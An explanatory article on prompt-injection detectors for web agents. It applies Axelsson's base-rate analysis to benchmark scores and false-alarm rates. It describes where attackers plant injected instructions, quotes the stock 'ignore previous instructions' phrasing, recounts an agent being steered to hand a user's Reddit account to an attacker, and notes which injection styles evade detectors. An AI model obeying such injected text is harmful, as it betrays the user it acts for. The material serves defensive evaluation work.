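# The base-rate fallacy in intrusion detection and the benchmark scores of prompt-injection detectors for web agents

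## Web agents, injected instructions and the detectors that look for them

A web agent is an AI system that reads web pages and acts on them for a user, for example by clicking links, typing into forms or sending messages. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker places text or an image where the agent will read it, hoping the agent will follow the attacker's instructions instead of the user's. Many developers use a detector, a program that labels each piece of web content as an attack or benign before the agent uses it. They choose among detectors by their scores on test sets.

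In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, that correctly labels 98.3% of their HTML test pages. Half of the test pages contain an attack. Attacks are presumably much rarer on the web, so anyone deploying such a detector has to ask how many of its alarms in daily use would be real. The computer scientist Stefan Axelsson asked the same question about intrusion detection in 1999 and found that when attacks are rare, even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms.

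### The agent loop

Suppose a user asks for a nonstop flight to New York on Saturday morning. The request goes to a service that runs a large language model, a program that takes in text (often images too) and produces text. *BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025) describes what follows as a loop. At each step the model either stops and reports to the user or calls a tool to open an address, read a page or fill in a form. The browser carries out the call and returns the result, the service adds the result to the model's input, and the model chooses again. A complicated task can take hundreds of calls.

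Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WAInjectBench*, write one step as

aₜ = f(oₜ, pᵤ, pₛ, Hₜ)

where f is the model, oₜ its observation of the page at step t, pᵤ the user's request, pₛ the developer's standing instructions (the "system prompt") and Hₜ the list of earlier actions, which some agents leave out. The output aₜ is an action, such as a click on a particular element.

An agent's observation of a page may be the raw HTML code, a screenshot, or the accessibility tree, which is a simplified outline that browsers produce for assistive software such as screen readers. Some screenshots have a numbered box around everything clickable. Chen and colleagues point out that converting a page from one form to another can remove or alter an injection. For instance, a comment in the HTML code never appears in a screenshot.

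The model receives the user's request and the page's text as one long input, and position alone does not distinguish instructions from data, as Liu (2026) notes in *Passing the Test You Trained On*. An attacker who tampers with the page changes oₜ to oₜ′, and the model may then output an action aₜ′ of the attacker's choosing. One such action often leads to more. In *WAInjectBench*, Liu and colleagues describe an agent that opens the user's Reddit profile and replaces the email address with the attacker's. Reddit then sends its verification codes to the attacker, who controls the account.

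### Who plants the instructions, and where

*AlignSentinel* (2026) distinguishes direct injection, which arrives in the user's prompt, from indirect injection, which arrives in outside content such as tool output. Web agents mainly face indirect injection.

One kind of attacker owns the site, or has broken into it and so has the same control. This attacker can add a pop-up, insert a nearly invisible form field, or change the page's pixel values so slightly that the screenshot steers the model but a human visitor notices nothing. The other kind is an ordinary user of an honest site, who can only post content such as a forum comment, a bug report or a product listing. In the VWA-Adv attack, the attacker alters only a product photograph, so that the program that captions images for the agent writes a caption containing an instruction.

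Injected instructions vary in wording as much as in where they are hidden. Crude ones tell the model to ignore its previous instructions. The *WAInjectBench* samples also include a caption that gives a product's price as $2.00 instead of $23.50, and a form label that presents its field as the right place for an address. Neither contains a command to do anything unusual. Benign pages also contain many commands, on buttons and in help texts. A benign item that resembles an attack in this way is called a "hard negative". Zhang and colleagues found that detectors trained without hard negatives memorised the vocabulary common in attacks.

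Chen and colleagues offer some evidence from real use about where injections sit on a page. Most of their 38,675 attacked pages carry injections from live websites that a commercial browser agent visited between September 2025 and September 2026. In about three quarters of the whole collection, the injection is in an ordinary paragraph, a block of user-generated content or the body of a shared document. Only 586 pages have it in hidden text and 246 in an HTML comment. These counts probably understate hidden placements, because the team wanted every injection to appear in all four versions of its page, including the screenshot, and moved or discarded those that failed the check.

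### Where a detector sits and how it decides

Liu sorts defences into three kinds. Developers can train the model to ignore instructions inside data, design the system so that untrusted data never reaches the component that plans actions, or run a separate detector over untrusted text. The detector is the easiest of the three to adopt because it requires no change to the agent or its model.

The detector sits between the tools and the model. In Zhang and colleagues' design, developers mark every tool that might return outside content (web pages, emails, calendar entries), and the detector scans whatever a marked tool returns. It scans the raw content before an AI summarizes it, since an injection could taint the summary. It scans long pages in chunks and flags the whole page if it flags any chunk. The system then replaces the flagged page with an error notice that doesn't repeat the malicious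 text. Other deployments drop the flagged content or stop the task and ask a human.

Detectors differ a good deal in how they work. The simplest method is to give a general-purpose language model a text and ask it to answer, with a 0 or 1, whether the text contains an instruction meant to manipulate an AI agent. PromptArmor, one of the detectors in *WAInjectBench*, does this with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Such a detector needs no training data of its own.

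An embedding-based detector uses the language model only to turn the text into a vector, a list of numbers. Texts with similar content get nearby vectors. A much simpler classifier then learns to separate the vectors of attacks from those of benign texts. Liu and colleagues' version uses a logistic regression trained on 500 samples of each.

Fine-tuning continues the training of the language model itself on labelled examples until it outputs the label. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 and BrowseSafe-Guard, which has 0.8 billion parameters, are both fine-tuned models. Chen and colleagues trained BrowseSafe-Guard on pairs of pages that differ only in the injection. They penalised the model for wrong labels and also for not scoring the attacked page higher than the clean one by a set margin, to keep it from relying on differences in topic or layout. In use, the text version of BrowseSafe-Guard scores a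 page in overlapping windows of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives the page the highest window score.

Known-answer detection is the odd one out, because it relies on a model's weakness. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *DataSentinel*, explain the procedure:

1. The detector picks a random string, the secret key, which the attacker does not know.
2. It gives a language model an instruction to repeat the key once and ignore the text that follows, and then appends the suspect text.
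3. If the key appears in the output, the text passes. If the key is missing, the model has probably followed some instruction in the text instead, and the detector raises an alarm.

*DataSentinel* takes this idea further by making the detecting model more susceptible to injections. Its training alternates between searching for injections that would hijack the agent's model but still let the detecting model return the key, and training the detecting model to follow those injections. The samples above reveal a gap in this approach. A false price gives the detecting model no instruction to follow, so it should still return the key and the page should pass.

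Detectors for images mostly carry over the same methods, with a model that accepts pictures.

Many of these programs output a score, and the operator chooses a threshold above which a score counts as an alarm. A lower threshold catches more attacks and flags more benign pages. A language model that answers only yes or no offers no such dial, which Zhang and colleagues consider a significant drawback of prompting. (There is a partial way around it where the operator can see the model's internal probabilities: Liu takes the probability of "Yes" relative to "No" as the score.)

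### Scoring a detector

Testers score a detector by running it on items whose true labels they know and counting the outcomes. Here are invented counts for 1,000 attacks and 1,000 benign pages, chosen to give scores very close to BrowseSafe-Guard's published scores on HTML.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack pages | 980 (true positives) | 20 (false negatives) | 1,000 |
| Benign pages | 14 (false positives) | 986 (true negatives) | 1,000 |

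A false negative is an attack that the detector misses, and a false positive is harmless text that it flags as an attack. For example, Liu found that PIGuard, a fine-tuned detector, gives its maximum score of 1.00 to a banking tool's message that a password has been updated.

The usual measures all come from these four cells.

- The **detection rate** is the share of attacks that the detector flags, 980 / 1,000 = 98%. Many papers call it the true-positive rate (TPR) or recall.
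- The **false-alarm rate**, or false-positive rate (FPR), is the share of benign items that the detector flags, 14 / 1,000 = 1.4%.
- **Precision** is the share of alarms that are real attacks, 980 / (980 + 14) = 98.6%. This is the quantity that the question about alarms in daily use asks for.
- **F1** is the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate, 2 × 0.986 × 0.980 / (0.986 + 0.980) = 98.3%. A harmonic mean stays near the lower of its two inputs, so a detector cannot make up for a dismal precision with a perfect detection rate.
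- **Accuracy** is the share of all items with the right label, 1,966 / 2,000 = 98.3%.
- The **attack rate** is the share of screened items that are attacks, here 50%. Other names for it are prevalence and base rate, and its symbol is π. It is a property of the test set (or of the web), and the detector has no influence on it. A test set with about as many attacks as benign items is a balanced test set.

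If we delete 900 of the attacks at random and keep everything else, the detector flags about 98 of the remaining 100 attacks and still raises 14 false alarms. With the same program and threshold, the detection rate is still 98% and the false-alarm rate is still 1.4%, but precision falls to 98 / 112 = 87.5% and F1 falls to 92.5%.

The detection rate uses only the top row of the table and the false-alarm rate only the bottom row, so the relative size of the rows cannot affect them. Precision uses the "Alarm" column, which adds up both rows, so it depends on their relative size, which was chosen by whoever assembled the test set. Williams (2020), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, derives this dependence for precision and F1, and remarks that the way to predict the change from one class mix to another does not seem to be well known.

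F1 also makes bad detectors look better on balanced sets. A program that flags every page scores 66.7% on the first test set above and 16.7% on the second. Accuracy also depends on the proportion of attacks, and can move in the opposite direction from precision. It rises slightly, to 98.5%, when attacks become rarer, and a program that never raises an alarm would be right on 91% of the second set.

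Another common measure, AUROC, does not depend on the choice of threshold. It is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold from the strictest to the loosest. AUROC equals the probability that the detector scores a random attack above a random benign item. If three attacks score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 and two benign pages score 0.5 and 0.2, the attack has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. If the test set held ten times as many benign pages with the same spread of scores, the attack would score higher in 50 of 60 pairs, and AUROC would stay the same.

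Researchers in several fields have considered it a defect that AUROC stays the same when positives become rare. They say it looks too optimistic in those cases and recommend measures based on precision instead. Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues tested this criticism by simulation in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* (2024). They built classifiers of fixed skill and ran them on sets of 10,000 items with one positive for every 1, 9 or 99 negatives. AUROC stayed the same across the three ratios, while the area under the precision-recall curve changed drastically. In one of their examples, the same classifier at the same threshold has a precision of 0.87 with nine negatives per positive and 0.39 with 99. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) also rejects the claim that AUROC is too optimistic, because the probability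 it expresses means the same thing at any ratio.

AUROC does not change with the attack rate, so it is a fair way to compare detectors across test sets with different attack rates, provided the items themselves are comparable. For the same reason, it cannot be used on its own to work out what share of alarms are real attacks, which does depend on the attack rate. AUROC also averages over every threshold, including those with false-alarm rates that no operator would tolerate. Richardson and colleagues show two classifiers with the same AUROC, one of which is clearly better at low false-alarm rates, and suggest computing the area under that part of the curve alone.

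A rate that doesn't depend on the class mix can still differ from one set of pages to another. The 1.4% in the table holds for benign pages like the 1,000 in the test. If hard negatives make up a larger share of the benign pages an agent visits, the bottom row changes, whatever the attack rate.

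## Why rare intrusions make most alarms false in Axelsson's analysis

An intrusion detection system is a program that monitors a computer or network and raises an alarm at signs of a break-in. Stefan Axelsson, then at Chalmers University of Technology, calculated how good such a program has to be for most of its alarms to be real. He first published the calculation in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999). A longer journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), also compares the result with published tests of detectors. The mathematics isn't specific to intrusions, so the same formulas apply to a detector that screens web pages, though the numbers differ.

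### A common mistake about probability

People commit the base-rate fallacy when they judge a case by the specific evidence about it and ignore how common such cases are. Kahneman and Tversky demonstrated this experimentally in *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973). They gave volunteers short personality descriptions, supposedly drawn at random from a file on 100 engineers and lawyers. One group heard that the file held 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and another heard the reverse. Both groups estimated the probability that each person described was an engineer. The estimates averaged 50% where engineers were the minority and 55% where they were the majority, although the mix should have made a large difference.

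When the volunteers were asked about a person they knew nothing about, they correctly answered 30% in one group and 70% in the other. But when they read a description written to be uninformative, of an able and motivated man whose colleagues like him, they ignored the base rate, and the median answer in both groups was 50%.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments* (Bar-Hillel, 1977) opens with a problem closer to intrusion detection, because the evidence comes from a witness with a known error rate. In a city, 85% of the cabs are Blue and 15% are Green. A cab hits someone at night and drives off, and a witness says it was Green. A court tests the witness under the same conditions and finds that the witness identifies each colour correctly 80% of the time. How likely is it that the cab was Green?

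The right answer is 41%, but the usual answer from 147 people in three studies was 80%. Out of 100 cabs, the witness would correctly call 12 of the 15 Green cabs green and wrongly call 17 of the 85 Blue cabs green, so only 12 of the 29 "green" reports would be true. In intrusion-detection terms, the witness has a detection rate of 80%, a false-alarm rate of 20% and a precision of 41%.

Bar-Hillel's explanation is that people rank information by how relevant it seems and ignore what seems less relevant. The witness describes the particular cab in the accident, while the city's mix of cabs seems to have nothing to do with it. *The base-rate fallacy in probability judgments* (1980), the published version of the study, reports that people do combine the two when both seem equally relevant. Meehl and Rosen had warned about the mistake before the experiments, in a 1955 paper that Bar-Hillel cites.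 They complained that the designers of psychological tests, and the clinicians who used them, judged a test by its hit rate alone.

Axelsson took the idea from the science writer Robert Matthews, who had applied it to rain forecasts in 1996 and to earthquake prediction in 1997. Times Higher Education reported that British forecasts were 83% accurate, but that rain falls in only about one hour in 12. If the 83% holds for wet and dry hours alike, then in 1,200 hours forecasters correctly predict rain for 83 of the 100 wet hours and wrongly predict it for 187 of the 1,100 dry ones. So, as Matthews claimed, a forecast of rain is more than twice as likely to be wrong as right. Most of the 83% comes from correctly predicting dry weather.

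### From a medical test to Bayes' theorem

Axelsson introduces the problem with a medical example. A patient tests positive for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. The test is 99% accurate, meaning that it is positive for 99% of people who have the disease and negative for 99% of people who do not. What is the probability that the patient is ill?

If a million people take the test, a hundred of them are ill, and 99 of those test positive. The other 999,900 are healthy, but 1% of them, or 9,999 people, also test positive. Only 99 of the 10,098 positive results are therefore correct, so the probability that someone who tests positive is ill is 0.98%. Axelsson admits to finding this surprising. False positives outnumber true ones because the test is wrong for 1% of each group, and the healthy group is almost ten thousand times as large as the ill group.

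In the general formula, I stands for an intrusion and A for an alarm. P(A | I) is the probability of an alarm given an intrusion, which is the detection rate (TPR). P(A | not I) is the false-alarm rate (FPR), and P(I) is the attack rate π. The operator wants to know P(I | A), the probability of an intrusion given an alarm. This is the precision, which Axelsson calls the "Bayesian detection rate". Taking a detection rate of 99% to mean that 99% of alarms are real confuses P(A | I) with P(I | A).

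Of all the items that the detector screens, a share π × TPR are attacks that set off an alarm. A share (1 − π) × FPR are benign items that set off an alarm. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

This is Bayes' theorem applied to alarms. With equal numbers of attacks and benign items, π and 1 − π are both one half and cancel, so precision is TPR / (TPR + FPR). On a balanced test set, any detector whose false-alarm rate is small compared with its detection rate therefore has a precision close to 100%. When π is small, a false-alarm rate of 1% is no longer small enough for high precision, because it applies to almost all the traffic.

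A second way of writing the theorem uses odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a probability of one in five means odds of 1 to 4. Dividing the share of true alarms by the share of false ones gives

odds after an alarm = π / (1 − π) × TPR / FPR

The first factor, the prior odds, depends on how common attacks are where the detector is used, while the second, the likelihood ratio, depends on the detector's detection and false-alarm rates. In the medical example, the odds of illness before the test are 1 to 9,999. The likelihood ratio is 0.99 / 0.01 = 99, so the odds after a positive result are 99 to 9,999, or 1 to 101. The invented web-page detector, with a detection rate of 98% and a false-alarm rate of 1.4%, has a likelihood ratio of 70, whatever pages it screens.

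The odds form also shows that a test can be informative even when most of its alarms are false. *A statistical fallacy of seismic importance* (Matthews, 2025) gives the example of breast cancer screening with a prevalence of 0.5%, a detection rate of 85% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. Only about 4% of the women who test positive have cancer, but a positive result multiplies the odds of cancer by 8.5, and further tests multiply them again. In Axelsson's medical example, a second positive result from an equally good test would make the odds 99 to 101, or nearly even.

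That multiplication is valid only if the two tests make errors independently. If the same harmless feature triggers both, the second alarm adds little evidence. Two detectors with similar training data may well flag the same benign items, so adding a second may not make up for the first one's imprecision.

### The installation and its audit records

To apply the problem to computers, Axelsson needed an attack rate, but he had no measurements of one. He therefore imagined a small site with a few tens of workstations, a few servers and a couple of dozen users. The machines all run UNIX and keep detailed security logs, together writing perhaps 1,000,000 audit records (log entries) a day. He assumed one or two attempted intrusions a day and used two in the calculation. An earlier study of the traces that intrusions leave in system logs suggested that an average intrusion affects about ten records.

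Two intrusions of ten records each make 20 intrusive records out of a million, so

P(I) = 2 × 10 / 1,000,000 = 2 × 10⁻⁵

or one in 50,000. Axelsson also counts in "events" of ten records each. The site then produces 100,000 events a day, of which two are intrusions. The ratio is the same, and the daily numbers are easier to picture.

A detector that catches every intrusion and has a false-alarm rate of 10⁻⁵, or one in 100,000, would raise two true alarms and, on average, one false alarm a day. Two thirds of its alarms would be real, which Axelsson gives as 66%. (The "0.66%" printed in the 1999 version is a slip, since "two thirds" appears in the same sentence.) Perfect detection is unrealistic, so he also considers a detector that catches 70% of intrusions. It would raise 1.4 true alarms and one false alarm a day on average, a precision of 58%.

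The table below extends the calculation to other false-alarm rates.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | Precision if it detects every intrusion | Precision if it detects 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.1 | 95% | 93% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 1 | 67% | 58% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 10 | 17% | 12% |
| 10⁻³ | 100 | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| 10⁻² | 1,000 | 0.2% | 0.14% |

Axelsson uses the row for 10⁻³ to argue that operators should measure false alarms against the number of intrusions they expect to detect, rather than against the number of false alarms they can handle. If a site can handle 100 false alarms a day, a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand meets that target. But at most two of the 102 alarms would be real intrusions, so precision would be about 2%, and Axelsson expects that nobody would still be paying attention by then. The false-alarm rate measures false alarms against the number of benign events, which is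 so large that almost any detector looks good.

Axelsson uses "false alarm rate" in two senses. He usually means the share of benign events that raise an alarm, but in a few places a false alarm rate of 50% means that half of the alarms are false, which is a precision of 50%. At his site, a detector with a 50% rate in the first sense would raise about 50,000 false alarms a day.

Axelsson did not expect intrusions to become common enough to solve the false-alarm problem. Faster computers would produce more audit records, and attacks were unlikely to grow faster than those records. If intrusive activity reached a share large enough to make a real difference, "say 30% or more", the site would have a serious problem of another kind.

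### How low the false-alarm rate has to be

Moving down one row of the table lowers precision far more than moving from perfect detection to 70%. Axelsson concludes that the false-alarm rate, not the ability to recognise intrusions, limits what a detector can do. In the odds form, halving the detection rate lowers the odds that an alarm is real exactly as much as doubling the false-alarm rate. But a usable detector catches between half and all of the attacks, so better detection can at most double those odds, while false-alarm rates can differ by factors of a thousand.

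This is why one can estimate precision reasonably well without knowing the detection rate. Meng's *Double Your Variance, Dirtify Your Bayes, Devour Your Pufferfish* traces a shortcut of this kind to the American radio show Car Talk. The hosts' puzzle involved a disease that affects 0.1% of people and a test with a 5% false positive rate. They reasoned that of 1,000 people, fifty test positive without being ill and one tests positive and is ill, so someone who tests positive has a one in 51 chance of being ill. Meng, a statistician, noticed that the puzzle had no exact solution because it omitted the share of ill people the test misses, but the hosts' answer was still about right.

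The hosts had in effect calculated π / (π + FPR). Meng proves that this shortcut never understates the precision as long as the condition's prevalence is no higher than the share of ill people the test misses, which is nearly always true of rare conditions. If the test misses 5% of ill people, the exact probability of illness after a positive result is 1.87%, and the shortcut gives 1.96%. For Axelsson's site, with a false-alarm rate of 10⁻⁵ and a detector that misses 30% of intrusions, the true precision is 58% and the shortcut gives 67%. The shortcut is accurate enough to judge whether a detector is anywhere near useful.

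The same algebra yields a rule for the false-alarm rate that a detector needs. Alarms are as likely to be real as false when the odds after an alarm are 1, that is, when

π × TPR = (1 − π) × FPR

Solving for the false-alarm rate gives FPR = TPR × π / (1 − π). When attacks are rare, 1 − π is almost 1, and so

FPR ≈ π × TPR

For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate has to be about as low as the attack rate times the detection rate. At Axelsson's site, with 70% detection, that is 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, or one false alarm in about 71,000 benign events. For nine alarms in ten to be real, real alarms have to outnumber false ones nine to one, so the false-alarm rate has to be nine times lower, at about one in 640,000.

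Most alarms can be false even when the detection rate is perfect. Matthews gives the example of a warning sign that precedes every major earthquake. The chance that such an earthquake strikes a given city in a given week is far below 1%. If the sign also appears in 1% of the weeks without an earthquake, most evacuations prompted by it would be unnecessary.

Meng also finds an exact version of the rule in terms of overall errors. Precision is one half exactly when the detector's total error rate, counting both missed attacks and false alarms, equals the attack rate. A program that never raises an alarm has this same error rate, because it is wrong only about the attacks. Most of a detector's alarms are therefore real only if it makes fewer errors than a program that does nothing. At Axelsson's site, such a program would be right 99.998% of the time, so most alarms from a detector with 99.9%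 accuracy would be false.

### Why the absence of an alarm stays reassuring

Rarity works the other way for events that set off no alarm. Bayes' theorem gives the probability that such an event is benign:

P(not I | no A) = (1 − π)(1 − FPR) / ((1 − π)(1 − FPR) + π(1 − TPR))

The term for missed intrusions, π(1 − TPR), is at most π, which is 0.00002. The term for benign events is close to 1 for any false-alarm rate worth considering. The probability that an event without an alarm is benign is therefore near 1 whatever the detection rate, which Axelsson calls the base-rate fallacy in reverse.

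At 70% detection, the imagined site misses 0.6 intrusions a day among almost 100,000 events without an alarm, so about one of these events in 167,000 is an intrusion. Without a detector, one event in 50,000 would be an intrusion, and each event would already be 99.998% likely to be benign. The detector improves the odds by a factor of a little over three, but an event without an alarm is probably benign mainly because attacks are rare.

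A high value of P(not I | no A) means that any single event without an alarm is very likely harmless. It doesn't make a low detection rate acceptable, because over a month the same detector misses 18 intrusions among three million harmless events. Whether a missed attack matters more than many false alarms depends on the consequences of each, which the formula leaves out.

### The detectors of the time

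In 1999 Axelsson doubted that any existing method could reduce false alarms to one in 100,000 while still catching 50% to 70% of intrusions. In the 2000 version of the paper, he checked this against three published studies. The studies cover signature detection, which looks for patterns typical of known attacks, and anomaly detection, which flags whatever is unusual for a given user or machine.

The largest study was a 1998 evaluation by MIT's Lincoln Laboratory for DARPA, the US Department of Defense's research agency. *Evaluating Intrusion Detection Systems*, by Lippmann, Fried and colleagues, describes the test bed. By Axelsson's account, it was a simulated network carrying artificial traffic modelled on real traffic at an Air Force base and a research institute. The team inserted attacks into this traffic, some meant to overload the network and others to take full control of a workstation.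 The participating systems all used signatures. Even the best detection rates for each attack type ranged from about 20% to 90%.

Warrender and colleagues (1999) applied six methods to records of the requests that nine UNIX programs made to the operating system. Most of the records came from machines in everyday use. The team trained the methods on part of the normal activity and counted false alarms on the rest, then inserted intrusions to measure detection. The methods included RIPPER, which learns rules from examples, and a hidden Markov model, a statistical model of sequences.

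Helman and Liepins (1993) asked a more theoretical question, how well any anomaly detector could perform. They also plotted results for two actual programs, a detector based on observed frequencies, which they considered close to the best possible, and an earlier tool called Wisdom and Sense. Both output a continuous score with an adjustable threshold.

Axelsson plotted all of these on a graph of detection rate against false-alarm rate, together with the required point at 70% and 10⁻⁵. Such a graph is misleading at the usual scale because all the points of interest lie very close to the vertical axis, so one of his figures shows only false-alarm rates up to 5% and the other stops at 0.01%. Points on the same straight line through the origin have the same ratio of detection rate to false-alarm rate, and therefore the same precision. For a precision above 50% at Axelsson's site, a detector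 has to lie above the line with a slope of 49,999. Catching more attacks by flagging more of everything does not help, which Axelsson illustrates with a program that takes anything with a large red nose for a clown and so finds every clown but also Rudolph the reindeer.

Both detectors from Helman and Liepins and two of the systems in the DARPA evaluation had false-alarm rates at least ten times too high. Several systems in the comparison exceeded the limit by a factor of ten to a thousand, and some of those still detected less than 70% of intrusions. Axelsson calculates that between one in ten and one in a thousand alarms at his site would have been real.

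The standard was strict but not obviously out of reach even then, since the best systems came close to the required point. These were the DARPA evaluation's top performer, whose name the organisers withheld, along with RIPPER and the hidden Markov model from the Warrender study. One RIPPER result almost matched the required point.

Axelsson gives several reasons to read the good results with caution. Wherever a study reported a range, he chose the most favorable value. He estimated some points from the published presentation because the numbers were missing, and he had to rescale the DARPA results, which assumed 66,000 events a day instead of 100,000. US export restrictions also kept him from examining the DARPA data.

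Axelsson's main worry about the DARPA evaluation is its benign traffic. When the organisers tried attacks that were new to the systems, detection rates fell sharply but false alarms did not rise. Axelsson suspects that this was because only the attacks were new. The benign traffic in the final test resembled the developers' training data, so a system that defined normal behaviour far too narrowly would still have raised few false alarms. Testers need unfamiliar benign data to measure a detector's real false-alarm rate, just as they need unfamiliar attacks to measure its real detection rate.

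Axelsson concludes that anomaly detection may have a long way to go and that the outlook for signature detection is less clear. There is little evidence for this contrast, as the conclusion about anomaly detection is based on two programs from a single study. The methods in the Warrender study learned normal activity and flagged departures from it, which is close to Axelsson's definition of anomaly detection, and two of them were among the best performers.

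### What the calculation leaves open

Bayes' theorem is certain, but Axelsson's result also depends on uncertain probabilities, which he calls subjective and wants replaced with measurements. In the 1999 version, he says he based the daily figures on the Lincoln Laboratory evaluation, whose organisers inserted the attacks themselves. If those figures include the two intrusions a day, his attack rate comes partly from a test set.

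An error in the assumed attack rate is easy to correct because, when attacks are rare, only the ratio of π to the false-alarm rate matters. If the site had 20 intrusions a day instead of two, a detector could have ten times the false-alarm rate and the same precision. With one intrusion every five days, its false-alarm rate would have to be ten times lower. The argument holds for any plausible attack rate, but the figure of one in 100,000 applies only to one hypothetical site, and it would be a mistake to quote it as a general standard for detectors.

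The figure also depends on what counts as one event. Axelsson says that he "somewhat skirted the issue" by fixing the unit at ten audit records, and suggests that different detectors and attacks call for different units. If the site instead treated each user's whole day as one event, two intrusions in different accounts among 24 users would raise the attack rate from 0.002% to about 8%, and a false-alarm rate of several per cent would look acceptable.

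But counting by user-day does not make detection easier, because a user's day contains more than 4,000 events and an alarm on any one of them flags the whole day. A false-alarm rate of 10⁻⁵ per event therefore becomes about 4% per day. If 70% of the intrusions are still detected, the site still gets about one false alarm and 1.4 true ones a day. An attack rate and a false-alarm rate can be combined only if they refer to the same unit. This applies directly to web-agent detectors that scan long pages in chunks.

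The model also uses a single detection rate for all intrusions, although some kinds are much easier to detect than others. It assumes that each intrusion leaves ten records, but someone who uses a stolen password may work in the system for days, which gives an anomaly detector far more data. Axelsson considers his scenario a better description of quick attacks, often over the network, where there is no long history to observe.

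Axelsson also had no data on the people who receive the alarms. His claim that a security officer would soon ignore a detector with many false alarms rests on studies of power stations, paper mills and ships, because nobody had run such experiments in intrusion detection.

The 1999 version is slightly more pessimistic than the 2000 version. Its abstract calls the required false-alarm rate "perhaps unattainably low". By 2000, some detectors had come close to that rate in at least one test, and Axelsson writes that much work remains to show that intrusion detection can meet it in practice, and that proving it cannot would take just as much work.

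## How web-agent detection benchmarks are built and what they report

Axelsson took his detection and false-alarm rates from tests that other researchers had designed. Anyone who repeats his calculation for web agents has to do the same, and the result depends heavily on which test they choose. Five recent collections contain both attacks and benign items. Liu and colleagues assembled WAInjectBench from published attacks. Zhang and colleagues built BrowseSafe-Bench, which Chen and colleagues later extended to BrowseSafe++. Overlapping teams at the National University of Singapore built the other two to test their own detectors, one for *WebAgentGuard* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) and one for *WARD* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

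| Test set | One item is | Attacks | Benign items | Attack rate | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAInjectBench, text | a passage from a page | 991 | 2,707 | 27% | detection rate, false-alarm rate |
| WAInjectBench, images | a picture or screenshot | 2,022 | 948 | 68% | detection rate, false-alarm rate |
| BrowseSafe-Bench | an HTML page | 1,835 | 1,845 | 49.9% | precision, detection rate, F1 |
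| BrowseSafe++ | a page in one of four formats | 9,175 | 9,175 | 50% | F1, accuracy, false-alarm rate |
| WebAgentGuard | page text, screenshot and user's request | 500 | 500 | 50% | accuracy, precision, detection rate, F1 |
| WARD-Test | page text, screenshot and user's request | half | half | 50% | accuracy, precision, detection rate, F1 |

At least a quarter of the items are attacks in every one of these sets.

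### WAInjectBench

Liu and colleagues collected samples from six attacks published by other researchers. Some attacks use text, such as a Reddit post with an instruction for the agent to visit a web address (WASP) or a form field for the user's personal data (EIA). Others alter images. For example, VWA-Adv alters product photographs, and WebInject alters the pixels of a whole page. The team split the text into passages of four kinds: comments and issue reports, emails and messages, image captions, and interface text.

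They then looked for benign passages of the same four kinds, because otherwise a detector could do well by telling emails from captions. The comments come from the Reddit and GitLab content in two research environments for web agents, and the emails and text messages come from the harmless portion of two public spam datasets. A detector could also tell captions apart by the program that wrote them, so the team produced the benign captions a second time with the captioning program used for the VWA-Adv attack captions. None of the text detectors flagged any benign caption from either program.

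The mirroring covers the kinds of text but not their proportions. Attacks make up 9% of the comments, 15% of the emails and messages, 28% of the interface text and 57% of the captions. They make up 68% of the images, partly because one attack text can yield many screenshots. The team inserted each of 62 EIA texts at eight places on a page, which gave 496 attack images. WAInjectBench is therefore only loosely "balanced". A detector that flags everything would have a precision of 27% on the text and 68% on the images.

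Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting the two rates that do not depend on the mix. For four detectors with adjustable thresholds, they also report AUROC, which lies between 0.52 and 0.61, barely better than guessing. They tested twelve detectors, including two that combine the others, and the table also includes majority-vote versions of those two.

| Detector | Input | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
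|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor (GPT-4o with a prompt) | text | 27.7% | 0.11% |
| DataSentinel | text | 18.2% | 1.08% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | text | 9.3% | 0.41% |
| Known-answer detection | text | 0% | 0.11% |
| Embedding-based classifier | text | 0% | 0% |
| Any of these five | text | 30.8% | 1.70% |
| Majority of these five | text | 5.9% | 0% |
| GPT-4o with a prompt | images | 38.1% | 0.21% |
| LLaVA-1.5 fine-tuned as a detector | images | 20.8% | 9.28% |
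| JailGuard | images | 6.8% | 4.54% |
| Embedding-based classifier | images | 2.9% | 0.32% |
| LLaVA-1.5 with a prompt | images | 0% | 0% |
| Any of these five | images | 49.8% | 13.82% |
| Majority of these five | images | 1.2% | 0% |

LLaVA-1.5 is an openly available model that accepts images. JailGuard makes altered copies of an image and raises an alarm if a model's descriptions of them differ too much.

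The low detection rates are averages over very different attacks. Of the 991 attack passages, 390 contain no explicit instruction, such as the caption with the false price, and the five text detectors together catch 17 of these. They also miss nearly all of the 216 pop-up texts, which surround an instruction with ordinary wording. PromptArmor detects 71% of the other 385 attacks. Giving equal weight to each of the eight groups in Liu and colleagues' results would raise PromptArmor's average from 28% to 43%.

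The same is true of the images. Slightly more than half of the attack images come from VWA-Adv and WebInject, whose changes a person can hardly see. GPT-4o flags nine of these 1,081 images but 81% of the rest, including three quarters of the pop-up screenshots, which text detectors often miss. A detection rate therefore depends on which attacks the testers collected and how many of each.

Counting an alarm from any of the five text detectors catches 31 more attacks than PromptArmor alone, but raises 46 false alarms instead of three. The combined false-alarm rate is almost exactly the sum of the individual rates, so the detectors rarely raise false alarms on the same passage. A majority vote removes every false alarm but reduces the number of detected attacks to 58.

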